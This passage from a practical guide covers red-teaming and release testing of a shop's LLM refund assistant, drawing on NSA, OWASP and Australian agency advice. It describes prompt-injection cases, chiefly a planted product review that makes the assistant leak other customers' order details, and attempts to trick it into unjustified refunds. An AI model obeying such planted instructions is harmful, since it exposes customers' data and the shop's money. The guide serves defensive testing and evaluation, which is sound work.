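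The NSA guidance applies most closely to the early steps because the agencies wrote it for organisations that run externally developed systems themselves. It also recommends having outside experts attack the system once it is ready to deploy. Its advice on prompt injection is more limited, mainly to validate and clean the input. An instruction hidden in a product review can pass such checks because it can be written in ordinary English.

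Newer government advice deals with agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, recommends testing agents in a sandbox, restricting them to approved tools, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, and repeating evaluations with different models, tools and levels of access. In a summary, the Centre (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks.

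OWASP and the government agencies agree that an operator should check where components come from, attack the system before release and test it again after changes. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also plans for tests before and after release. The operator must still decide how much failure to accept. OWASP leaves the thresholds to an organisation's risk, legal and security teams, and the NSA asks that results after a model update be "within acceptable limits". The shop must also judge whether a €100 refund is a low-risk task.

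### What to fix first

Suppose the scans of the new assistant produce four findings.

| Finding | Failed tests | Who can exploit it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes insulting poems on request | 180 of 1,000 | Any customer | An embarrassing screenshot |
| A planted review makes the assistant leak order details | 2 of 200 | Anyone who can post a review | Other customers' names and addresses reach a stranger |
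| Customers' searches return supplier prices | 1 of 1 | Any customer | The shop's purchase prices become known |
| A vLLM route lets callers change the weights without a key | 1 of 1 | Anyone on the office network | An attacker controls the assistant's answers |

The planted review is a more serious finding than the poems, even though the poems account for more failed prompts. Only the customer who asks for a poem reads it, unless he shares it. The planted review succeeds only 1% of the time, but if 500 customers a day ask for a summary that includes it, about five of them will lose their data every day. The OWASP AI Exchange also warns testers not to dismiss a serious outcome because it is rare. For agents, it ranks findings by how much the agent can do alone, whether the effect persists or spreads, and whether anyone can reverse it.

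The shop should therefore fix the planted review first, by blocking outside image addresses or removing the assistant's access to orders when it reads reviews. The vLLM route is harder to reach but could allow even more damage. The shop can close that route the same day, since a proxy rule may take only an hour. It should deal with the supplier prices next and the poems last.

A small team with two days could begin with five checks. It can compare the model file with the developer's hash, confirm that outsiders can't reach vLLM, send bad requests directly to the refund service, search for a marked supplier record from a customer's account, and plant a harmless instruction in a review. These cover the most direct ways for an outsider to take money or data. The large jailbreak scan can be delayed briefly for this assistant, but not for a public chatbot that answers questions on any subject,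 where harmful answers may be the main risk.

### Release thresholds and repeated runs

The shop should set its thresholds before it sees the results, because pressure to launch may influence thresholds set afterwards. For limits that code enforces, the threshold should be zero violations. If the refund service pays €101 even once, the shop has found a bug and should delay the launch until it has fixed it.

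No model is certain to meet such a standard, so the threshold has to depend on the possible loss. Suppose the shop expects 200 attempts a month to trick the assistant into an unjustified refund of up to €100. If it can accept an average loss of €100 a month, at most 0.5% of attempts can be allowed to succeed.

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs *n* attempts without a success, where

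(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For *p* = 0.5%, this gives 598 attempts. If one attempt succeeds, she needs about 950 in total to support the same claim. A scan of 50 prompts with no successful attempts would be far too small, since the true rate could still be almost 6%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester runs 60 different attacks ten times each, her 600 results cover only 60 attacks. Even if none works, about 5% of other attacks of the same kind might. She should use most of her budget on different attacks and repeat the most dangerous ones, because a model can refuse a prompt several times and then comply. OWASP gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. Fifteen attempts would still miss an attack with a 5% success rate almost half the time (0.95^15 ≈ 46%).

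An attacker who finds one working prompt will reuse it, so the monthly loss could be much higher than an estimate based on the average rate. A daily cap on the total refunds the assistant can pay without approval would limit that loss, whatever the scan missed.

### Human review of the results

The tester can check refund attacks against the dummy payment service's records, which show what it would have paid. Other results depend on a judge, and OWASP says that people still have to review automated tools' labels. Reading only the flagged replies would correct false alarms but would not find the failures that the judge missed.

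Suppose the judge flags 18 of 600 replies, and a reviewer confirms 12 of them. She then reads a random 100 of the other 582 and finds two more failures. This suggests the judge missed about 12 in total, so the true number of failures is nearer 24 than 12. The estimate is rough, because two failures in 100 are consistent with two to about 40 missed failures among the 582. If the threshold falls within that range, she should read more replies before the shop decides.

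The release also needs a limit on how many questions the assistant wrongly refuses. To measure this, the shop can send the assistant several hundred real questions from its old logs, with personal details removed, and count how many it refuses.

### After launch

The shop can give the assistant more authority gradually. In the first month, it might only propose refunds for an employee to approve. If the results are good, it could then pay up to €20 on its own, and later €100. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends phased deployment like this, along with rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the shop could suspend automatic refunds if the assistant pays more in an hour than it normally does in a day. The agencies urge caution because methods for evaluating agents are still immature, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity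 agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

Later changes rarely require all seven steps. If the shop updates its returns policy, it only has to check that the assistant finds the new passage and no longer uses the old one. After a vLLM security update, it should repeat the infrastructure scan and a sample of saved prompts. New weights require the file scan, both behavioural scans and the tests with planted documents. The NSA recommends a full evaluation whenever an operator changes the model version.

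Adding a tool can change an application's risks as much as replacing the model. If the shop lets the assistant send email, the model-level results remain valid, but a planted review that once produced only a false summary could now make the assistant email out customer data. The shop therefore has to repeat the application-level scan, including attacks that did no harm the first time.

The shop should run some scans on a schedule even if it changes nothing, because researchers keep publishing new flaws and attacks. It could check for new vLLM flaws every day, run its saved attacks every month and add new ones every quarter. It should also practise restoring the previous model with its system prompt and chat template, since restoring the weights alone would create an untested combination.
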